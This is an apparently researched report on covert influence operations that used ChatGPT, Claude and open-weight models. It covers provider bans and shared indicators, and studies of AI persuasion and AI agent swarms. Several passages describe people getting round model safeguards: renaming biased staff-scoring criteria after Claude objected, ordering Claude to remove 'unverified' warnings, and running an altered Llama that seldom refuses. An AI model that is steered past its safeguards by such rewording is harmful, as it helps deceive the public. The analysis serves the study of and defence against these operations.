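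The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the website on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and told it to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. They did not use it to write the articles or the country reports. They also had it write replies to real Substack users, usually asking them to follow the institute. One operator used it to write German posts against Ukraine and the German government for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck").

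The operators were less careful with the website. One article called Germany's former coalition of socialists, liberals and greens the "Svetofor coalition". Germans called it the "traffic light" coalition because of the parties' colours, and "svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. OpenAI concluded that someone had probably written the article in a Slavic language and machine-translated it.

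The institute's posts typically had few views, and its official accounts had few subscribers. The operation's Telegram channels did better, generally with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the whole operation at the lower end of Category Three. The institute named famous experts as members without their knowledge, which made it look authoritative but didn't help it reach their readers, since the experts couldn't recommend an institute they didn't know they belonged to. According to Meta, the operators also tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on real academic hosting sites. Meta acted against related activity on Facebook and Instagram after OpenAI shared information.

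OpenAI argued that the operation mattered more for what its operators had built than for its audience, and Brandt agrees. The operators could have expanded it later, and a journalist looking for a statistic might have cited the index. But this argument is about what the institute could have become. The Social Research Center, with real staff and its own research, would have been harder to expose by searching for copied sentences.

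The institute, which doesn't name a founder or leader, published a heated, unsigned rebuttal of *Le Monde*'s article about OpenAI's findings. The rebuttal did not address UNICEF's denial. These gaps don't show who runs the institute. OpenAI found traces suggesting that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but could not determine their relationship to the operators in Russia. They may have been partners or may have known as little as the researchers in Latin America.

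### Radio Lengo Songo

In the Central African Republic, the operators had a radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcasts on 98.9 FM in the capital, Bangui. Wagner created and funded it in 2017, according to All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026). In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Russian speaker in Bangui who used Claude to produce material for the station every day. Anthropic linked this user to Politology and believes he was its local media coordinator.

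The user had Claude turn his topics and talking points into scripts, briefings, graphics and posts. He told it to include arguments for Russia and against France, and to avoid formatting that makes text look AI-generated. Most of the activity Anthropic sampled supported the Central African Republic's government or Wagner, or attacked France or the domestic opposition. The content was meant to sound to listeners like the work of Central African journalists.

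Claude also did much of the station's personnel work. The user had it write contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", along with job descriptions and a three-strikes procedure for dismissing staff. He scored employees' articles with criteria that Claude had written and asked it whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude pointed out that the scoring had a political bias, he gave the criteria neutral names and continued to use them. Claude had therefore not replaced the station's newsroom, which still had human staff whose work he wanted to control.

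The user also arranged for the material to reach the national broadcaster. In return for airtime, the operation offered places on SputnikPro, a training programme for foreign journalists run by the Russian state media group Rossiya Segodnya. Claude could prepare a script, but the operators needed this offer to get it on air. Listeners could then hear official Russian material as part of ordinary national programming.

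The station had spread false stories without any known help from Claude. In May 2024 it published a photograph of Joseph Figueira, a Belgian-Portuguese consultant for an American aid organisation, under a headline about the arrest of an American spy. All Eyes on Wagner describes the article as the first in a regional media storm that accused him of working for the CIA.

PPLAAF's *Russian Disinformation Methods in the Central African Republic* describes other, even older methods. A local man, Yalike-Ngonzo, paid journalists about $15 to place stories in newspapers and supplied radio stations with "experts" who supported the government and its Russian partners. His Russian contact also had him organise fake demonstrations outside embassies. The operators already had ways to distribute a message and make it look local, and Claude let them write it faster.

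The chatbots cost very little compared with the rest of the operation. Leaked files on the network, which its members call "the Company", record €7.3 million for disinformation, according to Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda machine*. In July 2026, All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* described two invoices, from April and May, for basic subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude at a little over €20 each. The report connected the invoices to Artur Tevosyan, a leading Politology figure in the country.

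All Eyes on Wagner and INPACT, the organisation behind it, gave Anthropic the tip that led it to the account it banned, and their reporting independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. Anthropic's report doesn't name the account's user. The Claude invoice may well belong to the same account, since both are linked to someone who worked for Politology in the same country, but neither Anthropic nor INPACT has publicly matched them.

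Anthropic placed the operation in Category Four because the station broadcast its content every day, Telegram channels amplified it and local news outlets carried it. The broadcasts are a weak reason for the higher rating, because the station was part of the operation. Anthropic put the Iranian opposition network linked to the MEK in Category Two, although that network had television and shortwave radio, because it distributed its material through its own media. The local news coverage is a better reason, provided that the outlets were independent of the operation. A radio station owned by propagandists can still have many real listeners, so the scale may understate the reach of an operation that owns its outlets.

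### Writing for Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT

Four other Claude users worked for media organisations openly owned by the Russian state. One was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova. He used Claude to turn Moldovan and Romanian news, polling data and posts by opposition figures into Russian-language articles for Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the state news agency RIA Novosti. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, he also amplified fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu.

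Another user, a contractor, wrote articles in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik, supervised by one of its presenters. An employee of a Russian state-owned outlet used Claude for captions, headlines and voiceover scripts meant for live television. The source material came from Russian news agencies, the defence ministry and the foreign intelligence service (SVR). Anthropic confirmed that at least one of these pieces went on air. It traced other output to Sputnik Africa and to the English-language newsroom of RT, the Russian state broadcaster.

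The material Sputnik and RT publish under their own names isn't covert, but the way it moved between outlets was. Several Russian and Moldovan outlets repeated the former editor's stories, so a reader might have thought each had confirmed them. The Spanish-language contractor also supplied a Telegram channel that posed as independent local commentary. In one case connected to Russian state media, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

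The outlets provided professional editors, established channels and airtime. Claude did the work of a sub-editor or translator, and Anthropic says this let one employee produce far more than he could have alone. A caption that RT broadcast would have reached the same viewers even if a person had written it.

Anthropic says state media gave the operations in its report their widest authentic reach, but it didn't assign this case a category on the Breakout Scale. Only some of the examples it could match to published material had a measurable audience. One of the former editor's posts appeared word for word on a Telegram channel in the Sputnik Moldova network, where it got about 2,000 views, far fewer than the most popular Fish Food tweet.

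## Do refusals and bans stop the operators?

After a refusal, a user can usually reword the request or take it elsewhere. For example, the Russian speaker who supplied Radio Lengo Songo got around Claude's objection to his biased staff ratings by giving the criteria neutral names. The provider can go further and ban the user's accounts. It can also share indicators, which are traces such as web domains and account names that let other companies find the same operation and act against it.

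### The plan against Japan's prime minister

In mid-October 2025, the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. According to OpenAI, his plan had six parts:

- Post and amplify negative comments about her.
- Attack her stance on immigration, partly through fake email accounts in which "foreign residents" complained to Japanese politicians.
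- Use fake accounts and real Japanese internet users to create pressure over the cost of living.
- Accuse her of far-right leanings.
- Stir up anger about American tariffs, to distract from Japan's relations with China.
- Spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped for a while. At the end of the month, he had ChatGPT polish a status report on the campaign. The report covered five of the six parts, all but Inner Mongolia, and claimed that the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support.

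The refusal didn't prevent the campaign, and it is hard to tell whether it slowed it down. Most of the accounts OpenAI found dated from late October, about two weeks after the refusal, but the operators may have needed that time anyway. The refusal may have made their content worse. Their first hashtag was in clumsy Japanese, and one of their memes had a Chinese heading over a Japanese caption. But the user had asked ChatGPT for a plan, and OpenAI doesn't mention any request for Japanese text, so the refusal may not explain these errors. The operators also used AI images that don't appear to have come from OpenAI's models. Pixiv listed four of one account's five cartoons as AI-generated.

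Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) put the refusal in its headline, but ChatGPT did edit the same user's reports. The refusal didn't lead to an immediate ban, as the account was still open two weeks later. OpenAI doesn't say when its investigators first noticed the user. It learned far more from the reports, which revealed a whole programme, than from the plan that ChatGPT refused to help with. If ChatGPT had turned down both requests, the user might have left, and OpenAI would have known about only one proposal.

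The user called that programme "cyber special operations". According to one report, 300 operators worked on it in his province alone, and other reports mentioned similar teams elsewhere in China. At different times he mentioned more than 100 tactics for identifying, pressuring and silencing critics. Some were ordinary trolling, but others went well beyond social media. In one incident he described, operators posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident in the United States that their public statements had broken the law. In another, operators forged US county court documents to persuade a platform to take something down, though a security official admitted that the operators had not followed through.

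OpenAI could check only part of this. The user wrote that his colleagues had created fake Bluesky accounts in the names of leading dissidents, so that the names would already be taken if the dissidents moved there. OpenAI found five accounts impersonating one of them, Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024. It also found an X account whose posts linked two of the programme's targets. In January 2025 the account posted nine replies to the dissident known as Teacher Li, some of them insults. It then posted nothing until 19 November, when it published five tweets with the hashtag against Takaichi.

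The reports also described systematic use of AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, mostly with open-weight models that the operators ran on their own machines. The user claimed that teams in his province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in pictures. OpenAI couldn't confirm this. If it is true, the operators had a substitute for ChatGPT before it refused any of their requests, and the ban only stopped one official from using ChatGPT as an editor.

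### Two operations that came back

A provider can ban an account for breaking its terms of use without proving to anyone else that the user ran a covert operation. Location is often the simplest ground. OpenAI could have banned the operators who promoted the International Burke Institute just for connecting from Russia, and Anthropic could have banned its Iranian users for the same reason. OpenAI can also ban users for breaking its rules on political campaigning, fraud and scams. These grounds are broader than the definition of a covert influence operation, so a provider can act before it knows whom the user works for.

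In August 2024, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts of Storm-2035, an Iranian operation. Microsoft had warned on 9 August that Iranian actors were setting up fake news sites and impersonating activists ahead of the US presidential election (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI used Microsoft's information to search its own records and announced the ban a week later. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024), the operators generated long articles for five websites, some posing as progressive outlets and others as conservative ones, and short comments for a dozen X accounts and one Instagram account. They produced some of the comments by asking the model to rewrite other people's posts.

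Microsoft had reported some of the websites, but nobody had connected them to the social media accounts until OpenAI saw the same ChatGPT users writing for both.

The operators were back by June 2025, when OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) reported a second ban. OpenAI had also found Iranian accounts writing for the operation in February, so the gap was at most about six months. The operators wrote prompts in Persian and asked for roughly a dozen tweets at a time, in English or Spanish, on subjects such as Scottish independence, Irish reunification and the rights of Latinos in the US. All of the comments OpenAI traced went to X. The X accounts posted only this material, and many used pictures of young women whose phones hid their faces. At least once, an account that usually wrote in English about Scotland slipped and posted in Spanish about Gaza.

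OpenAI rated this version lower on the Breakout Scale than the original because it was active on only one platform. But OpenAI thought the operators were trying harder to separate their lines of work. If they were now writing their website articles with another company's model, OpenAI would still have seen only a small operation that tweets. The lower rating could mean that the first ban had hurt the operators, or that they had learned from it not to do everything through one provider.

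Stop News, the Russian operation with fake news brands in Africa and Britain, made less effort to hide its return. OpenAI first found it in 2024 by looking for indicators that Meta had published. OpenAI listed four of the operation's web domains, including Newstop Africa's, which lets others recognise the sites but doesn't take them offline. It also gave indicators to the authorities and to the platforms that carried the material. A year later, OpenAI banned a new set of accounts writing for the same brands, and Newstop Africa was still the operation's African website.

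In 2024 the operators used OpenAI's image generator heavily, often for bright cartoons meant to catch the eye, but in 2025 they rarely asked for images and had moved into video. They pasted long Russian texts into ChatGPT and had it turn them into scripts. For the most elaborate videos, they then split the script into two-sentence pieces, asked for a description of the pictures for each one, and had the whole script translated into French. They appear to have fed the descriptions to another company's video generator, which OpenAI couldn't identify. One finished video had a French spelling mistake in a caption ("ces" for "ses") that wasn't in ChatGPT's translation. The caption was probably transcribed from the soundtrack and not proofread by anyone with good French.

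The operators went elsewhere for footage, but for text they came back to the company that had banned them, so the ban did not simply displace them to other tools. The drop in AI images is better evidence that exposure had an effect. VIGINUM, the French agency, observed that the operation's use of them had "fallen drastically" since Meta and OpenAI published their reports. OpenAI's report had singled out those images as unusual, so the operators may simply have cut back on them because they drew attention.

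### Other chatbots and models without a provider

Some operators did move to another provider. The actor behind A2Z and the Kenyan marketer both turned up on Claude after OpenAI banned them. Others were using several models while their accounts still worked, so a ban from one would only inconvenience them. The No Bell user, who wrote about African politics, asked ChatGPT for prompts to use with Google's Gemini and then asked it to alter a picture that Gemini had apparently made.

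Operators who run an open-weight model themselves have no provider to refuse their requests or ban them. The best-documented case is CopyCop, also called Storm-1516, a Russian network of fake news sites. Recorded Future, a security company, attributes the sites to John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Russia, with support from a Moscow think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Its report *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts more than 300 of the network's websites set up in 2025.

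Recorded Future believes that the network writes its articles with an "uncensored" version of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3, meaning one that someone has altered so that it seldom refuses. Dougan told French television that he ran his own models, and the programme showed some of his code, which called a tool for running models locally. A server connected to him had a login page for a chat program of the same kind. According to the US Treasury and the *Washington Post*, the GRU helped pay for the machines. Recorded Future is less sure which version of Llama he used and names two candidates.

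Dougan's stated reason was the models' politics. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that "there are no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news" and called for training without what he saw as Western bias. He said he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to train on. Recorded Future does not report that a ban drove him to this, though a model whose answers contradict a user's views on Ukraine would have a similar effect.

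Altering a model to stop it refusing can also make it worse at following instructions, and Recorded Future found signs of this on CopyCop's sites. In February 2025, one site published the model's reply instead of an article, including a statement that its knowledge ended in January 2023. Another published reply contained a statement that the input text was unclear and a request for more context. Both replies mention a request for JSON, the format that LKM also required from Claude. Publishing them was careless, but CopyCop's operators also seem to have had trouble getting usable output.

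The errors don't appear to have mattered much. Recorded Future says that CopyCop's false stories regularly get high engagement from real people, because sympathetic influencers spread them and the network backs them with staged interviews and deepfakes. Most of the AI-written articles are filler to make a fake newspaper look active. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's invented stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 republished rewritten news. A weak model is good enough for filler that few people read, so this is the work an operator can most easily move to where a provider can't see it.

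He also hadn't stopped using the better models. The leaked files from his operation contained prompts to Claude as well as to Qwen. Operators also run their own models for reasons other than bans, such as secrecy, cost or a government's preference for domestic software.

### What platforms do with shared indicators

A ban leaves an operator's social media accounts and websites online, so the provider usually has to ask somebody else to remove them. After the first Storm-2035 ban, OpenAI published the operation's five web domains and gave further information to the US government, election campaigns and other companies.

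OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) reports that Meta, after receiving OpenAI's information, linked the Instagram account to an Iranian network it had disrupted in December 2022. The operators had therefore continued or resumed their work after Meta's earlier takedown. By October 2024 the X accounts pictured in OpenAI's report had also been suspended, although OpenAI doesn't say whether X acted on its tip.

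Cause and effect are clearer in a hacking case from June 2025. A Russian-speaking user had built malware with ChatGPT's help and hidden it in a copy of a tool for video gamers. OpenAI worked with the company that hosted the code, and the company removed it. One company could delete the malware because it was in one place, whereas an influence operation's material is usually spread over many accounts and copied by strangers. NPR's *X takes down accounts associated with Russian influence operation group* (2024) reported that, around the 2024 US election, X had suspended several accounts named by the government and researchers, some of which had posted videos with the marks of Storm-1516. Two of the three videos had circulated widely, and other accounts still hosted them.

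X's larger suspensions in 2026 are harder to connect to any provider. In August it said it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about American data centres. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm posting anti-AI data center sentiments* reports that X's sample posts used the same illustrations as OpenAI's June report on Data Center Bandwagon. X credited its own safety team. It could have found the accounts by itself, or started from OpenAI's report or a private tip. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X gave no details of the operators, their reach or what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. If the farm was as large as X says, the data centre posts that OpenAI wrote about came from a tiny fraction of its accounts.

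The same is true of the 13,000 accounts that X suspended in October. X's statement, reproduced by enikos.gr's *Το X ανέστειλε περισσότερους από 13.000 λογαριασμούς σε επιχειρήσεις ξένης επιρροής* (2026), attributes the suspensions to "proactive sweeps and investigations" and mentions no outside help. UA.News' *X suspends more than 13,000 accounts ahead of US elections* mentions that OpenAI had exposed a Russian and an Iranian operation a week earlier, which might suggest a connection, but the targets don't match well. X's accounts discussed American politics and candidates, while OpenAI's Russian case was mainly about Latin America and Ukraine. Outsiders can't compare X's accounts with the ones OpenAI saw without evidence from X. The suspensions are evidence that a platform can remove accounts in large numbers, but not that providers' tips work.

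### Moving the operators or wearing them down

One could argue from these cases that bans only move operators around. The campaign against Takaichi went ahead without ChatGPT's advice, Storm-2035 and Stop News returned, and CopyCop runs its own models. New accounts are also easy to create. The Bangladeshi headline writer rotated through 29 of them, and the Russian-speaking hacker signed up with temporary email addresses and abandoned each ChatGPT account after a single conversation.

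But these examples aren't a fair sample, because there is no return to report when an operator gives up after a ban or comes back unnoticed. We therefore can't infer much from two known returns about how many of the dozens of banned networks came back. A ban can also hinder an operator who does return. Someone who opens a new account for every conversation has to explain the project from the beginning each time and can't build up the kind of shared memory that the MEK network gave its agent. An agency whose whole production line depends on one model's output format would have to test and rebuild it on another. I expect these obstacles to matter most to small firms and least to a police force with hundreds of staff, though none of the published cases measures their effect.

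The stronger argument for looking for these accounts is that providers learn from them. In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI started with some AI-generated social media posts and exposed a website full of copied research that its models hadn't written. The Chinese user's status reports gave outsiders a rare inside description of the "cyber special operations". Both discoveries came from somebody at OpenAI reading what the operators wrote in ChatGPT. They didn't require bans, and the bans then cut off that source of information.

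A provider that delays a ban can learn more about the operation, but the operation keeps using its model in the meantime. Publishing a report helps platforms and researchers find the operation in its current form, but it also helps the operators design the next version. Uncle Spam may have changed its posting hours after Meta commented on them, Stop News cut back on the images OpenAI had described, and Storm-2035 separated the lines of work that OpenAI had connected.

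The intelligence also depends on operators continuing to use American chatbots. If they move to models on their own servers, no provider will have their drafts or their reports to superiors. Investigators would have to rely on the kind of evidence Recorded Future used against CopyCop: a login page, stray text in an article, and the operator's statements on television.

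## Does AI make influence operations more productive or more persuasive?

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) forecast how language models would help propagandists. Researchers from OpenAI, Georgetown University and Stanford University published it in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out and more than a year before OpenAI's first report on influence operations. They expected cheap text to attract more propagandists, enlarge their campaigns and give an advantage to firms that work for hire. They thought models might hold personal conversations with targets. They also expected messages to become more persuasive, because a model can write better than a propagandist who barely knows the target's language. Messages would be harder to detect too, because models can vary the wording, and investigators had often caught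 earlier campaigns by their copied text.

The forecast drew on an October 2021 workshop of 30 experts, and Goldstein and colleagues called their task "inherently speculative". They were highly confident that propagandists would find language models useful, but not about how propagandists would use them. Some of what they described has since happened. For-hire firms were among the first operators OpenAI banned, and the MEK network used Claude to help write private messages in a real activist's name.

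Making an influence operation more productive doesn't necessarily make it more persuasive. With AI, an operation could publish ten times as much without changing anyone's mind. It could also write a much better argument but fail to get anyone to read it.

### A news site before and after it adopted AI

Before chatbots, influence operations took a lot of people. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, about 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week at their height in 2016. If both figures cover the same work, each person produced two or three items a week on average, so writing may have taken up only part of their time.

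The best measurement of what AI adds comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site in a Russian operation that the BBC and Clemson University exposed in December 2023. The operators published invented stories there so that others could cite them as American news. One story falsely claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. Most of the site was ordinary-looking news that made it seem real. Similar sites with AI-written articles soon followed, including those in the CopyCop network.

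Until September 2023, DC Weekly's operators copied articles word for word, mainly from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, and replaced the source's name with their own. On 20 September they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The date comes from a story published that day, which still contained a notice that GPT-3 had generated it. Other leftover text showed that the operators had asked for articles favouring Republicans, and that a model had scored articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to use.

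This switch let Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compare the same operation with and without AI. They analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, about 94 a day. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the baseline period. Output had fallen in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier period before that as the baseline, which made the measured increase smaller.

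Something else could have changed at the same time, such as the operation's staff or budget. Faster writing is an unlikely explanation, because copying an article takes less work than having a model rewrite it. AI may have helped more by choosing stories and adding a political slant to sources that lacked one.

Wack and colleagues also concluded that the site covered a wider range of subjects. They used a topic model, which treats each article as a mixture of topics, and calculated the entropy of each mixture:

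$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the article about topic $i$. An article about a single topic scores zero, and the score rises as the article is spread across more topics. The average rose by about 55%, from 0.29 to 0.45, although the paper describes this as almost double.

A more serious problem is that the measure describes individual articles instead of the whole site. A site with one article about football and another about tax would score zero if each kept to its subject, even though the site covered both. The change in sources is better evidence that the site's range widened. According to a separate classifier, the site covered guns, crime and international affairs more in October than in June, and American domestic news less. The increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine, but they say the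 shift could have been an accidental result of adopting AI.

To test persuasion, they showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, choosing ten from each period. Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement with their main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The operators had therefore increased their output without a detectable loss of quality. The older articles used text that RT and The Gateway Pundit had written for their own readers, which is harder to match than the clumsy English of many fake accounts. But participants were paid to read the articles, so the survey can't show how many people would have read them otherwise.

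Other evidence on productivity is mixed. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report for Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found that AI had increased the speed and scale of production. But *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, by the contractor Two Six Technologies, reports that Russian and Chinese inauthentic accounts halved their number of posts between 2024 and 2026. Their original posts didn't get longer, and the number of accounts active on X stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. The company thinks the operators are probably using AI to improve their posts instead of writing more of them.

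Both findings could be right. A fake newspaper needs a constant supply of articles to look active, while an X account that posts constantly is more likely to look automated. The contractor can also count only the accounts it recognises, so its figures might miss an operator who used AI to make accounts more convincing. X claims to have found a single bot farm of 200,000 accounts, which suggests that the contractor's count is either far too low or leaves out accounts that rarely post.

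### Fourteen minutes with a chatbot

Experiments provide stronger evidence that AI can persuade. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared real foreign propaganda articles with versions written by GPT-3. Americans who read GPT-3's text became more likely to agree with the propaganda's claims. When a person edited the prompt or selected the best output, the AI text was sometimes as persuasive as the original. In *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026) discussed later research in which conversations with chatbots shifted voters' preferences between candidates.

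*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of AI with skilled people. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

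| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them were then coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said in their place, but they still lost.

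The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could say. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing which partners were making things up, which would help propagandists.

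The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation, 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude raised donations by 21p compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised them by under 7p.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new donation decision. A two-point change after a single conversation could still matter in a close election, but only if a campaign had held that conversation with a great many voters.

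### Why these results don't apply to most posts

Participants in these experiments were paid to hold a conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes in the first three experiments. But most people who come across a fake account on X can scroll past it in a second. High Five's ten-word comments were also too short to contain the dozens of claims that gave the AI its advantage.

AI could still help an operation that writes short messages. Even when its messages were limited in length and speed, the model matched debaters who were about twice as persuasive as ordinary online workers. An operator might therefore replace an average employee with a model roughly as persuasive as a champion debater, but the operation would still need real people to keep replying.

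Hackenburg and colleagues also note that reach varies far more than persuasiveness. AI was just under three times as persuasive as the ordinary workers, while views of the six Fish Food tweets differed by a factor of more than 2,600. An operator who could improve only one would usually gain more by finding a larger account.

The operation most like the experiments was the MEK's impersonation of an activist on Telegram, because it took place in real conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only persuaders who were strangers to the participants, and warn that AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people know and trust. An impersonator tries to exploit that trust, so the effect, which nobody has measured, could be larger or smaller than in the experiments.

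Posts may also persuade people without a long argument. People tend to believe a claim more after seeing it repeatedly, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* raises the possibility that AI could strengthen campaigns that rely on repetition by rewording the same message for many accounts. The posts would look less like copies, but the same person would still have to see several of them for the repetition to affect them.

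Influence operations may not even aim to change beliefs. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, an interview with Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, two of the researchers behind the DC Weekly study, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) write that Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what they talk about. A newer study from the same Clemson group traces false stories about Zelenskyy from social media to Google searches. A survey about agreement would miss this kind of success, because people can reject a story about Zelenskyy's yachts and still argue about it.

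### Could AI agents find their own audience?

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that AI could help with distribution as well as writing. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that:

- keep lasting identities and memories;
- work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content;
- adapt in real time to people and platforms;
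- need little human oversight;
- can operate across platforms.

The service that had Claude direct over 100 personas in 2025 already had the first of these features and worked on two platforms.

Schroeder and colleagues start with the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation. One per cent of users saw 70% of its content, and the operation had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI could remove some of the limits of a human workforce, which is expensive, posts at a human pace and can try only a limited number of approaches.

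A swarm of AI agents might map social networks, join vulnerable communities and win followers with messages written for each community. The agents could stay for months and post around the clock. They could also like and repeat one another's opinions in different communities, so a reader would see the same view from several people who seemed independent. Because people judge an issue partly by what others seem to think, this false consensus might influence a reader even if no single post was convincing.

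Schroeder and colleagues also describe ways to have an effect without attracting a large audience. A swarm could harass a journalist until she withdrew from public life. It could also fill the web with false articles for AI companies to collect as training data, a tactic known as LLM grooming. They give the example of the Pravda network, whose sites repeat articles across hundreds of domains but have few human visitors. If this worked, popular chatbots would distribute the propaganda. The design of the sites is evidence that someone may be trying it, but doesn't show how often chatbots repeat the claims.

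According to the paper, these harms would depend on several conditions, especially on platforms continuing to reward engagement over authenticity. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the argument to democracy and development in Africa.

One objection is that an AI agent starts without followers, just as a human operator does, and a platform may ask for proof that the agent's account belongs to a person. Hackenburg and colleagues expect these checks to become stricter as AI improves. BISI's *AI in State-Directed Influence*, a short note from a small institute, also argues that distribution is still the bottleneck, because cheaper content can't override a platform's algorithm.

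A swarm also needs many views to learn which posts work. If 1% of viewers responded to one version of a post and 1.5% to another (both rates are invented), a standard statistical test would need about 7,750 views of each version to detect the difference reliably. At 250 views per post, about what Storm-2035's tweets got, the swarm would need 31 posts of each version, which a thousand accounts could easily produce. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms with enough feedback could run millions of small tests, but a million tests of this size would need over 15 billion views, and an operation that could get that many would already have solved the problem of reaching people.

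Agents would probably help most with tedious, long-running work, such as giving a thousand accounts the slow, apolitical start that some operations already use. The agents would still have to avoid leaving a shared pattern that a platform could detect. Schroeder and colleagues propose continuous monitoring for unlikely coordination, though they expect attackers to learn to imitate real grassroots movements.

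DiResta, who also co-authored the 2023 forecast, wrote in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026) that generative AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains unclear whether those campaigns influence public opinion. Her assessment supports the forecast's predictions about production more than its suggestion that campaigns might become highly persuasive.

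### Agents on social media in 2026

The most direct evidence of AI agents in use comes from a *New York Times* report of September 2026, summarised in Anews' *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026). Besides the Chinese campaign, unnamed US officials and security researchers described a state-backed Iranian campaign and two by private Israeli companies. A longer version of the report, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), says the agents handled every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating messages, but that the campaigns were crude.

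The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans, shared memes critical of the Republican Party and had nearly 80,000 followers. Meta had removed what looks like the same network in August. According to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), the network had only 35 accounts, and about 79,400 Instagram accounts followed at least one of them. The operators also asked politicians and news outlets to collaborate on content, without success. Meta judged the campaign's reach "moderate", which is wider than that of most state-backed campaigns.

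Axios reports that the operators used AI to make some of the content, including memes, but it doesn't report that AI agents ran the accounts. The officials may have had evidence that Meta didn't share. Even if agents did run the accounts, a few employees could manage 35 of them, so the campaign's following isn't good evidence that a swarm is powerful. Popular memes may explain the following just as well.

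Agents don't yet seem to be common in influence operations. Two Six Technologies says Russian and Chinese operators are not widely adopting them. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that leaked documents suggest GoLaxy, a Chinese company, used generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, but that doesn't necessarily mean agents ran them.

One of the Israeli campaigns comes closer to a swarm. IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, used agents based on the Chinese model DeepSeek to comment on Israel's coming election on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. Some comments supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him. US officials said the agents had created thousands of accounts. But according to the Israeli news site ynet, IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, told the *New York Times* that the company had bought about 10,000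 accounts and that agents had run about 1,000 of them. If he is right, the agents didn't handle every stage of the campaign.

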